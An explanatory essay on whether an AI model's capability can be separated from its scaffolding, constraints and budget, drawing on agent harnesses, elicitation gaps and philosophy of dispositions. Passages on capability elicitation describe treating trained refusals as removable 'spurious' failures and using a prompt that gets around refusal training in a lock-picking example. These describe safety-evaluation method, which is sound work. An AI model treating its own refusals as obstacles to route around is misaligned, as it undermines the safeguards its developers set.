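# Can an AI model's raw intelligence be separated from its scaffolding and constraints?

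## Models, scaffolds and product limits

The raw intelligence of an AI model means the ability that would remain without the software that runs the model and the limits its developer has put on it. People use the idea when two performances do not match. For example, a developer claims that a model is more capable than the product built on it, or a critic objects that a record score was due to the software rather than the model. In another case, one model gets two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, because two different programs ran it. People who use the idea in these cases assume that part of a performance can be attributed to the model alone.

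Researchers disagree about that assumption. People ordinarily credit the model, as when a laboratory tests a model and announces what it can do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out tasks, argues instead that performance belongs to a model and its software together. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test set-up if it leaves out how the testers got the model to perform.

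### The model and its context window

A model is a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes the model as a function, y = LM(c), from a context c to an output y. Text enters and leaves as tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model takes in text, often with images, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. Because this choice involves chance, the same input can produce different answers.

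*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, describes the model on its own as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. In a chat, the tenth reply can refer back to the first question because the program behind the chat window sends the earlier conversation along with each new message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, working this way. Because every request carries the history, the total text sent over a conversation grows roughly with the square of its length. When a request begins with text that OpenAI's servers have already processed, they can reuse their earlier computation. This reduces the computation needed but gives the model no information that the input lacks.

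Each model has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens that one call can use. When a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the program replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, a step that engineers call compaction. The next call can't use anything the list omits. If a fact has to outlast the session, the software stores it in a file or database and adds it to a later input. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines the software around a model by its job, which is to supply everything useful for the task at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

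### One turn of an agent loop

That software is the scaffold, which many sources call a harness. A single call to the model produces text. The scaffold gets work done by calling the model repeatedly and acting on its output, and a model running in such a loop is an agent. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a software project's README file. One turn runs as follows.

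1. The scaffold builds the input. Codex puts together general instructions, a list of tools with a description of each (among them a shell, which runs commands on the computer), a note on which folders the shell may write to, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request.
2. The model produces an output, which is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool. Here it is a request to run a command that prints the README.
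3. The scaffold runs the command and appends both the request and the printed file to the input. The old input stays in place as the beginning of the new one.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer input. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, perhaps hundreds of times, until an output contains a message and no tool request. That ends the turn.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, reduce the loop to three procedures and one model call. With their symbols put into words, it reads:

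- input = build(state)
- answer = a sample from the model, given the input
- result and new state = update(state, answer)
- repeat until stop(state) holds

The state contains the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the outside environment and the remaining budget. The model appears in one of the four lines. Everything else is scaffold, including the step that executes an action. Guo and colleagues point out that a tool call proposed by a model has not yet been executed, and the scaffold may check, reject or repair it.

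Many scaffolds second-guess the model's output, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scaffold that never does so and leaves all reasoning to the model. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built a scaffold that generated eight candidate actions at every step and kept the one scored highest by a second network, which had been trained on 8,947 human ratings. That scaffold therefore contained trained judgement of its own. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the scaffold makes extra calls to the model under test for some of its work, such as summarising old turns. The line between model and scaffold thus separates a set of weights from everything else, which is not the same as separating reasoning from routine processing.

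Sources use "scaffolding" and "harness" differently. Hugging Face's glossary reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, format) and "harness" for the program that drives the loop, but acknowledges that products use "harness" for both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the terms as synonyms. For the wider sense of "harness", *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The wider sense is the useful one for asking what belongs to the model. An evaluation harness is different software, which hands out test tasks, records the runs and grades them.

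### Limits inside and outside the weights

A constraint is anything that limits what a deployed model does. The model, its scaffold and its constraints make up the system a user interacts with. What it takes to remove a constraint depends on where it is applied.

| Constraint | Where it sits | How one lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal of some kind of request | In the weights | Further training, sometimes a different prompt |
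| Trained habit, such as handing in half the work | In the weights | Further training, or reminders from the scaffold |
| Written rules in the input | Outside, but effective only if the model follows them | Edit the text |
| Filter that checks requests or answers and blocks some | Outside | Switch it off |
| Missing tools, permission checks, sandboxes | Outside | Grant access |
| Caps on tokens, time or number of requests | Outside | Raise the cap |

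A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox and also includes a written description of that sandbox in the model's input. The sandbox applies regardless of what the model outputs, whereas the description can only influence that output. The sandbox doesn't cover tools that a user adds from elsewhere, so those tools need their own safeguards.

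Constraints in a model's weights are hard to separate from the model itself. An engineer can switch off a filter without changing the network, but removing a trained refusal by further training changes the weights and, strictly speaking, produces a different model. METR (2024), in guidelines for evaluators, nevertheless treats refusals as "spurious" failures because it thinks a small amount of training would probably remove them. It puts "laziness" and a model's mistaken claim that it cannot use the internet in the same category. METR describes its categories as informed guesses and had not confirmed them by experiment.

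### A notation for scores

S(M, H, C, B) is the score of model M in scaffold H under constraints C with inference budget B. The inference budget is the computation, tokens or attempts that the model may use on a task. The tasks and the grading rule stay fixed. Wang and colleagues use a closely related notation, in which an agent is a pair of model and harness, and they count limits and budget as part of the harness or its state. Treating C and B as separate variables lets us ask how the score changes when someone lifts a filter or raises a cap and leaves everything else the same.

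Two features fit more than one of these categories, so we assign them by convention. A product's token cap would ordinarily be called a constraint, but we include its size in B. A trained refusal is part of M, and C specifies whether it is in force. If someone trains the refusal away, we label the retrained network M⁺ rather than M.

Since outputs vary from run to run, S is an average over repeated attempts, and the choice of average matters. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds from the chance that all k do. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will pass three in a row about 42% of the time and at least one in three about 98% of the time. The 98% figure may be the relevant one for a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but the 42% figure is the relevant one for a company that lets an agent answer its customers.

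Papers often report scores without important details of how the model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers from 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. Some of these papers covered reasoning models, which can write out long intermediate working before they answer. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models disclosed whether the testers had that mode switched on.

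Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, by prompting, scaffolding, more computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score under the best conditions anyone has found, marked with a plus, and the score under some other stated conditions, marked with a zero:

G = S(M, H⁺, C⁺, B⁺) − S(M, H₀, C₀, B₀)

If the best conditions include further training, M⁺ replaces M in the first term, and it is then debatable whether the training drew out an existing ability or added a new one.

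To see how the gap can vary, suppose a company sells model M as a chat assistant that cannot run code, and testers give M 100 spreadsheet tasks under five sets of conditions.

| Invented conditions | Score |
|---|---|
| The product: chat scaffold, filter on, 20,000 tokens per task | 34% |
| Chat scaffold, filter on, 500,000 tokens | 36% |
| Scaffold that runs code, filter on, 20,000 tokens | 49% |
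| Scaffold that runs code, filter on, 500,000 tokens | 62% |
| Scaffold that runs code, filter off, 500,000 tokens | 67% |

The elicitation gap of the product is 67 − 34 = 33 percentage points. Removing the filter accounts for 5 of these points in the code-running scaffold, presumably because it had blocked harmless tasks. The effect of the larger budget depends on the scaffold. It adds 2 points in the chat scaffold, where there is little use for extra tokens, and 13 in the code-running scaffold. Changing only the scaffold adds 15 points and changing only the budget adds 2, but changing both adds 28.

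The gap also depends on how hard people have searched for better scaffolds. Finding one next month would widen the gap even if the model and the product stayed the same, and a gap of zero may only mean that nobody has looked.

METR tested the effect of scaffolding in 2024, but with models from 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models. On 195 tasks, with 500,000 tokens for each, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 30% in a basic scaffold with two tools and 38% in METR's most elaborate scaffold, which had eight candidate actions per step. The difference of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant. Changing the model made a much larger difference. The raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% in the basic scaffold, although METR had spent only a day or two on prompting it and expected more effort to help.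 Two well-known open-source agent programs, though more elaborate, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model.

### Three readings of raw intelligence

The phrase "raw intelligence" can refer to at least three quantities, and people slide between them.

One measure is the **minimal-scaffold score**, which is S with H as thin as possible. The limiting case is a single model call with no outside action, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats as the degenerate form of an agent. Even that call needs some scaffold, because somebody has to write the prompt. In Codex, a server also arranges the instructions and tool descriptions into the form the model was trained on. METR had to add worked examples of agent behaviour to the prompt before it ran the raw GPT-4. What counts as minimal is therefore a choice, and one that suits one model may handicap another. A buyer who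 plans to put a model into their own software wants this score, because it compares models before any vendor's engineering is added.

Another is the **best-elicited score**, the highest S that reasonable effort can reach. Testers remove constraints, raise budgets and may train the model further. Safety evaluators want this score because someone who steals the model, or a patient user, will keep trying after a prompt fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines reasonable effort as what a motivated bad actor would put in, but notes that there is no clear boundary because some further improvement is always possible. The same paper cites work that raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with tools, written-out reasoning and other techniques. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for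 Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI requires its signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to both likely misusers and the expected use.

These two scores can rank models in opposite orders. A hypothetical model M might score 30% from a single call and 67% at its best, while a rival, N, scores 38% and 58%. N has more raw intelligence if that means performance with minimal scaffolding, but less if it means the best performance that can be elicited. More testing under either set of conditions would not settle which definition is right.

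The remaining candidate is a **general ability**, which researchers infer from many scores on many tests, much as psychologists infer general intelligence from a battery of tasks. It is not itself a value of S. The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI is one attempt at an overall measure. Gringras and Salahshoor, who use it to rank models, report that its scale sets GPT-5 at 150 and is based on data from about 165 models. Scientists want such a measure because it might predict how a model will do on a task that nobody has yet given it. But every score in such an index was obtained with some scaffold, under some constraints and with some budget. Averaging the scores removes the influence of those conditions only if they do not favour some models over others.

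## What it means for a model to be able to do something

A score records what a model did under one set of conditions. Saying that a model *can* do something is also a claim about occasions that nobody has tested, and a single success or failure doesn't settle whether it is true. Philosophers have argued over such claims since the early twentieth century, mostly about people and ordinary objects such as glasses and poisons. In 2024 the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapted that work to AI models. Their definition is a good place to start because it comes with a procedure for testing it.

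### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who build and test models already rely on a definition of ability, though they seldom state it. On this definition, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. Background conditions are everything about a test apart from the network and the questions, such as the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking tokens, the tools and any filters. In the notation for scores, these are H, C and B, so a model can do a task if S is high for at least one combination of the three.

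Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could have the ability and fail because of bad light or a distraction, or lack it and guess correctly, so a single attempt doesn't settle the question. The definition therefore requires reliability. A program that picked every token at random would have some chance of printing any correct answer, but it would have almost no real abilities. How much reliability is needed depends on the task. For generating hate speech, a single success may be enough to worry about.

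Reliable success on a test doesn't prove the ability the test is meant to measure. Kevin might have memorised the labels of all the test vases, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin cite real cases of both kinds. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using simple rules such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. GPT-4 had memorised most of a published set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

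To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add an "if" to the definition:

A model M can do X if there are background conditions in which, reliably across questions about X, M succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

They describe an output directed at doing X as the model "trying" to do X, without taking a view on whether models have intentions. Saying that an output is directed at adding two numbers gives a possible explanation of it, which we can test by checking its predictions about what would happen if the input were different.

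Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but changing "what is" to "what is the sum of" should not. Now suppose the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question. The answer would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, so the model was not trying to add. If the user had told it to output a random number between 50 and 60, the answer would vary even when only the wording changed. When testers change the numbers, they have to check that the sum changes too, since 24 + 33 is also 57.

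Testers must separately decide what counts as success, including which questions represent the task and which answers are right. If they choose poorly, the result is irrelevant. If they test Kevin only on vases from another dynasty, his score is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, we can split a score into parts that show what the added "if" does:

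S = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) + P(no attempt) × P(success | no attempt)

The bar means "given", and the last term covers coincidental successes. Suppose two models each score 9%, with no coincidental successes. One attempts a tenth of the questions and gets 90% of those right, while the other attempts them all and gets 9% right. Harding and Sharadin's definition depends only on P(success | attempt), so the first model may well have the ability and the second probably lacks it. They also classify techniques by whether they change the chance of an attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds. Worked examples in a prompt partly raise the chance of an attempt, because they show which task the user wants. Asking for written-out reasoning raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Training a model on human preferences mostly lowers the chance that it attempts harmful tasks and, in their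 view, doesn't change its chance of succeeding at most of them if it tries.

Harding and Sharadin's testing procedure follows from their account of ability. Testers put many questions to the model under several sets of background conditions. They discard every output that doesn't count as an attempt to answer, using a criterion they must choose in advance, and look for a set of conditions in which the remaining outputs are reliably right. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs remain and 9 are right, the success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%. Those 10 outputs may also have been answers to the easy questions. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence gets weaker as testers discard more outputs.

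Systematic mistakes are harder for the test to handle. Imagine a model whose sums always come out one too high. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so under the test it counts as trying to add and failing. Yet "it adds the numbers and then adds one" explains its answers better than "it adds". If we insist on the best explanation, the model isn't trying to add, and its wrong answers no longer count against its ability to add. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way of applying their definition, and they admit that behaviour alone won't always settle which explanation is best. They would also accept evidence from inside the network, such as experiments that alter its representations. Only such evidence could distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions.

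### Finks, masks and missing rackets

Definitions of the form "it would if it tried" are much older than AI. Philosophers call properties such as fragility and solubility "dispositions", which an object has even while nothing is happening to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability" and "capability" among the terms they have used for dispositions. The simple conditional analysis defines each disposition by a single conditional, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

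David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, called this analysis false and credited the refutation to C. B. Martin. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a machine, the "electro-fink", that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but "current would flow if a conductor touched it" is false. If the machine works the other way round, it makes a dead wire live on contact, so the conditional is true of a wire that is dead. Schrenk (2010) writes in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that the conditional is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disposition.

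In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from its production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too and that the disposition to protect it belongs to the sorcerer. His revised analysis therefore looks for a cause inside the object. A thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it has an intrinsic property that, if kept long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. An intrinsic property is one that doesn't depend on the thing's surroundings. The property must also be everything the thing itself contributes to causing the response.

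A mask, by contrast, leaves the property in place and blocks its effect. A person who swallows a poison and then its antidote survives, although the poison hasn't changed. Alexander Bird used antidotes against Lewis's analysis in 1998, and *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) also concludes that the repair deals with finks but not with masks. Lewis had already considered the objection. He would correct the definition of a poison to "kills if someone swallows it without its antidote", and he suspected that the dispute was about book-keeping. That may be fair for poisons, which have few antidotes. For an AI model, the corrected definition would have to exclude every unhelpful prompt, missing tool and tight budget, so it would end up describing the conditions under which the model succeeds.

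Ordinary limits on AI models resemble masks, which keep an ability from showing, more than finks, which remove the ability when it is tested, because a prompt can't remove anything from the weights. A product can have a fink, though. If a service sends every request about explosives to a smaller model, the product loses the large model's knowledge just when a tester looks for it, even though the large model, which never runs, still has that knowledge.

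The word "can" is also ambiguous in everyday use. A tennis champion who has left her racket at home can play tennis in one sense but not in another. Philosophers say she has the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability, which also requires the opportunity. Harding and Sharadin's definition covers general abilities. To determine a product's specific abilities, they hold fixed everything the user can't change, which in a web application often leaves only the prompt free to vary. A model behind a perfect filter therefore has the general ability to produce harmful text but not the specific one. They compare it to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which you can break in the general sense but not while it is wrapped.

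It is also possible to have a specific ability without the general one. Kevin could keep a job with an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has memorised, and a model that has memorised the answers would do well in a product where no new questions came up. So when a developer says its model is more capable than its product and a customer says the product can't do the job, both may be right, because the developer may be describing a general ability and the customer a specific one.

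Another old problem with defining ability through trying is that someone may be unable to try. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines recent theories that define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, and finds some of the same faults as in the older conditional analysis. In a well-known case from Keith Lehrer, a man has such a horror of blood that he cannot bring himself to take a red sweet from a bowl. He would take one if he tried, but he can't try, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. A model with strong enough refusal training might be in the same position.

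### Whether the capability lies in the weights

Lewis's verdict on the sorcerer's glass suggests a short argument that capability belongs to the model alone:

1. Models with identical weights behave identically in identical conditions.
2. The conditions can change while the weights do not.
3. So the capability lies in the weights.

The claim about identical weights is true with two small corrections. Weights are only numbers, so the two networks must also share an architecture, which specifies how to combine those numbers with an input. The models then assign the same probability to each output, though they may not produce the same output. With these corrections, the claim matches Lewis's principle that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

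Conditions can just as clearly change while a model's weights stay the same, but that alone implies nothing about capability. The argument also needs the premise that changing only the conditions never changes what a model can do, and this is the premise people dispute.

Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions depend on things outside the object that has them. A key has the power to open a certain door, but if someone changes the lock, the key loses that power even though the key itself hasn't changed. Her doctoral thesis, *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999), makes the same point with vulnerability, which an object can lose when someone builds a fortress around it. Lewis disagreed, and so does Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, partly because it seems to him that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. On a view like theirs, the key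 only ever had the power to open locks of a certain shape, rather than that door as such, and it keeps this power when the lock is changed.

An AI model can be described in the same two ways. Suppose a model can book rooms through a hotel's website but fails after the hotel redesigns the site. One could say that it lost an ability even though its weights didn't change, or that it kept the ability to use sites laid out like the old one. I don't see that the facts favour either description. But anyone who wants to treat the capability as a property of the weights alone has to include the conditions, such as the site's layout, in the description of the capability.

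The weights fix the whole relation between conditions and scores, and no scaffold can alter it. Once M is chosen, S(M, H, C, B) has a definite value for every choice of scaffold, constraints and budget, whether or not anyone has tried it. In this sense capability is intrinsic. But "M can do X" summarizes that relation, and anyone who makes that claim has to decide which conditions count. The invented model for spreadsheet tasks scored much higher at its best than in its product, and both scores are facts about the same weights.

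When we describe glasses and people, we can usually assume a standard set of conditions without stating it. Almost any solid breaks if hit hard enough, but we call something "fragile" if it breaks from a modest blow at ordinary temperatures. Kittle argues that an ability is defined partly by a set of circumstances, along with what triggers it and what it produces. Someone who can walk can't walk in every situation, but we can leave the circumstances out of the description because people live in much the same ones.

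Models have no shared habitat of that kind. The conditions of training are perhaps the closest equivalent, since training adjusted the weights to suit them. But training has several stages with different kinds of input, and some models improved when users asked them to write out their reasoning, which nobody had trained them to do. A product's conditions matter to its customers, but the same model may be used in many products. Harding and Sharadin choose the conditions in which each model does best. This makes sense if we want to know what could happen, but it overstates what users will ordinarily get.

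Even the boundary of the model is partly a convention. Harding and Sharadin draw it around the bare network, so the procedure for turning text into tokens counts as a background condition. They defend this choice as useful, since testers vary such procedures between evaluations and it makes sense to count only what stays the same as part of the model. By that rule, a tool that accompanied a network in every evaluation could become part of the model. They add that a sufficiently complex scaffold seems to produce a new model.

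Recent technical definitions of capability also include conditions. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that take images as well as text, breaks tasks into steps that depend on one another. For example, a model has to read the figures in a chart before it can add them up. The paper defines "intrinsic capability" at a step as the chance of success when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps. "Natural capability" is the chance when the tester supplies nothing, and "resilience capability" is the chance when the tester supplies false results. Even "intrinsic" capability is therefore defined under a specific condition. A model that adds perfectly but misreads charts would have high intrinsic capability at the addition step and still perform badly in use.

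*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items with similar conditions. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, since the question may have been ambiguous or the grading software may have misread the reply. The definition handles this kind of noise well, but not an obstacle that all the tests share. If a model needed a tool that none of the tests provided, it would fail consistently, and the definition would count that as a lack of capability.

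### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Harding and Sharadin extend the distinction to all abilities and hold that background conditions affect a model's performance but not its competence.

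The distinction changes what counts as a fair comparison. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that the same test can limit people and machines in different ways, so equal conditions aren't always fair. Suppose a person and a model both classify photographs, but the model's software shrinks each photograph before the network receives it. If the person does better, we don't know whether they are better at recognising objects or only had a better look at them. Harding and Sharadin apply this to comparisons between models, and would test each model under the conditions that suit it best. They criticise HELM, a large comparison of language models from 2022, for giving all models the same style of prompt. HELM's designers had already argued that prompting is part of how users behave. I think Harding and Sharadin's approach suits the question of what a model can do, while HELM's suits the question of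 what a typical user can do with it.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways in which people judge language models unfairly by human standards. One is to treat every failure on a test of some competence as proof that the model lacks it. The other is to deny the competence when the model succeeds by a method unlike ours. The second point needs care, because a method unlike ours can also be a bad one. BERT's method was both, and it broke down once researchers wrote sentences on which the simple rules gave wrong answers. The objection to such a method is that it fails on new cases, not that people wouldn't use it.

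Critics can fairly complain that the distinction lets a model's defenders blame any failure on the prompt, the tools or the time limit. Harding and Sharadin's definition makes this easy because, under it, a model can do X if at least one favourable set of conditions exists. One good experiment can establish that such a set exists, but no finite series of experiments can rule it out, because none covers every set of conditions. Their procedure tries several sets, so if it ends in failure, the testers have learned only that none of those sets worked.

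An excuse for a model's failure is more credible when it identifies a specific obstacle and makes predictions that testers can check. If a model fails at chess puzzles because it can't follow an unusual board notation, it should improve when testers switch to a common notation, and it should also do badly on other tasks that use the unusual one. METR's list of "spurious" failures is untested, but it does identify specific obstacles. An excuse that identifies no obstacle, or a new one after each failed trial, gives us no reason to believe the model has the ability. Sceptics who attribute a success to memorised answers need the same kind of evidence, which they can usually get by testing the model on new questions.

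The definition also leaves out how much work it takes to find the right conditions. A model that does a task at the first plain request and a model that does it only after a month of prompt-writing both count as able. That is acceptable for defining "can", but it makes the definition a poor guide for a buyer, and a safety evaluator would also want to know how long the search took.

### A refusal, a missing notepad and a supplied answer

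Suppose a user asks a model how to pick a certain kind of lock, and it declines. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the refusal isn't an attempt, so testers don't count it as evidence for or against the ability. That seems right, since a model can decline whether or not it knows how to pick the lock. If ability meant doing the thing on request, the refusal would show that the model lacked it. To find out whether the model has the ability, testers need conditions in which it does attempt an answer, such as a prompt that gets around the refusal training. If the instructions it then gives open the lock, the model had the ability even when it refused.

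A filter, like the sorcerer, is outside the thing it protects, but a trained refusal is in the same weights as the knowledge about locks. Lewis's analysis allows for this because it lets one object have two opposite dispositions at once, each based on a separate intrinsic property. The refusing model would be disposed both to explain the lock and not to explain it.

Harding and Sharadin point out that their account has more trouble with a model that refuses perfectly, so that no prompt ever produces an attempt. Such a model would resemble Lehrer's man with the red sweets, and they are unsure whether "if it tried, it would succeed" would be true or false. One repair, taken from work on human ability, requires that some action be open to the model and lead to success if the model tried it. An action is open to a text model to the extent that the model is likely to produce a text that performs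 it. Ability then comes in degrees, because a network gives nearly every text some tiny probability. The account also needs a threshold, or the program that picks tokens at random would count as able to do everything.

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 small products and a lot of carrying, and nearly everyone needs paper to do it. A model that must answer at once has the added difficulty of printing the leading digits first, which a person doing long multiplication works out last. It may succeed if it has a notepad where it can write down intermediate steps. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model can multiply the numbers even when it has no notepad, because its attempts succeed under some conditions, just as a tennis champion can still play tennis when she doesn't have her racket. Someone who follows Kittle would distinguish two abilities, multiplying with notes and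 multiplying without them, and say that the model has only the first. Philosophers who think a notebook can be part of a person's mind might count the notepad as part of the system that does the multiplying.

I find it most useful to say that there are two abilities, because this lets us predict what will happen in each setting. The general claim also has some merit, because a blank notepad only provides storage and the model writes every digit on it.

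If a model uses a calculator to multiply, whether the model "can multiply" depends on whether we mean a particular process or only getting the result. Lewis gives examples of both kinds of meaning. A man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish ends up broken after a blow, but calling it fragile would be misleading at best, because fragile things break by a more direct process. HIV mostly kills by weakening the body's defences so that other infections can kill, and everybody still calls it lethal. "Can do arithmetic" is like "fragile", at least in a classroom, while "can break into a company's network" is like "lethal" because only the outcome matters. A safety evaluator who asks about break-ins therefore has no reason to discount the steps that a tool performed.

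Harding and Sharadin added their "if" to deal with a model that is given the answer. Under the older definition, a prompt containing the number 57 would be one of the "some conditions", so every model that can copy would count as able to add. Some researchers claim that a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any output. If they are right, the older definition would count models as able to do nearly anything. The test for attempts excludes the crude version of this case, because a model that only copies still outputs 57 when the numbers to be added change.

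A model can also pass the test for adding by looking up the answers. If the prompt contains a table of a thousand sums, the model can find the right line, and its answer will change when the numbers change but not when the wording does. To detect this, testers have to alter the table. If the table gives 23 + 34 as 59 and the model answers 59, it read the answer from the table instead of adding. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* measures "resilience capability" with the same kind of experiment, in which testers supply false results and record how the model responds.

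Yet the same paper's "intrinsic capability" depends on giving the model the correct answers to earlier steps. Supplying the figures in a chart isolates the model's addition if the task is to add them up, but gives away the answer if the task is to read the chart. The input is the same, so whether it counts as help or cheating depends only on how the task is described.

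## Drawing out an ability or adding one

Putting a table of sums in a prompt lets a model answer addition questions without adding. Other kinds of help are harder to classify. A prompt can explain a method, and further training can teach one. Anyone who defines ability by what a model does under its best conditions therefore has to limit what those conditions may contribute. Without a limit, the definition runs into a trivialisation argument:

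1. A model can do a task if some elicitation makes it do the task reliably.
2. For almost any model and almost any task, some prompt, external memory or further training makes the model do the task reliably.
3. So almost every model can do almost everything, and saying that a model "can" do something tells us nothing.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject or restrict a premise. Harding and Sharadin require that the model try to do the task, which rules out prompts that give it the answer but not prompts that give it a method. Suppose a model follows complete instructions for long division. Its answers change with the numbers, and the best explanation is that it is dividing, but this doesn't settle whether it could divide before it read the instructions.

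### What the universality results prove

The theory of computation gives Premise 2 some support. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a table of rules. For every function that a mechanical procedure can compute, some Turing machine computes it. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other by reading a description of it from its tape. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete, or computationally universal, if it too can simulate any Turing machine.

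Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing-complete, in the sense that a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute any computable function when given the right finite prompt. Each function needs only one prompt, which works for every input. Neither the transformer nor the prompt can simply contain the answers, because both are finite and there are infinitely many functions and inputs.

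The prompt in this proof is a program made of simple instructions: move left or right along one of two tapes, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the current symbol is 0 (or 1), or halt. The transformer carries them out one at a time and records each step in its output, which serves as its working memory. If a Turing machine needs t steps for a procedure, the transformer needs at most on the order of t log t written steps.

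The theorem establishes that one such transformer exists. This doesn't imply premise 2, that almost every model is like it. Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer for the proof instead of training it on data. They also assume exact arithmetic and as much room for written steps as the procedure needs, whereas a real model rounds its numbers and has a limited context window. Somebody also has to write the program. A new laptop is universal in much the same sense, but we wouldn't say it can play chess until it has a chess program.

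Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, added an external memory and a simple loop to Google's trained model Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing its weights. Without such additions, a model that reads inputs of limited length and always picks the most probable token is equivalent to a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states. In each cycle, the loop fetches a prompt from memory, inserts the symbol at the current tape position and sends the result to the model. The model's output specifies what to write, which way to move on the tape and which prompt comes next.

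Schuurmans's prompts reproduce a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Because one of the states treats both symbols alike, the model receives only 29 different prompts. He ran all 29 and got the right output each time, which completes the proof. The model's task is simple enough that a few lines of ordinary code could also do it. In each cycle, the model reads an if-then statement and prints one of two strings that are already in the prompt. The unlimited part of the computation comes from the memory.

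Some of the models that Schuurmans tried failed at even this small part, and he couldn't get reliable results with "if, then, else" statements. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), treats the earlier result's reliance on external software as a weakness and argues that a language model can be universal without an external memory.

Training can also bring out computations that nobody put into a network. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) took small transformers with random weights and trained only the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers at the input and convert numbers back into token probabilities at the output. The layers in between stayed random. With 1,024 numbers per token, these networks typically scored 100% on four tasks: adding modulo 199, adding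 ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance and finding the value paired with a given marker in a list. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers could already do these computations and needed only a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs.

Their experiment used toy problems, so it does not prove the result for all tasks. The method also did not work on every network. Random networks with only 16 numbers per token scored 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained networks of the same size reached 97.2%.

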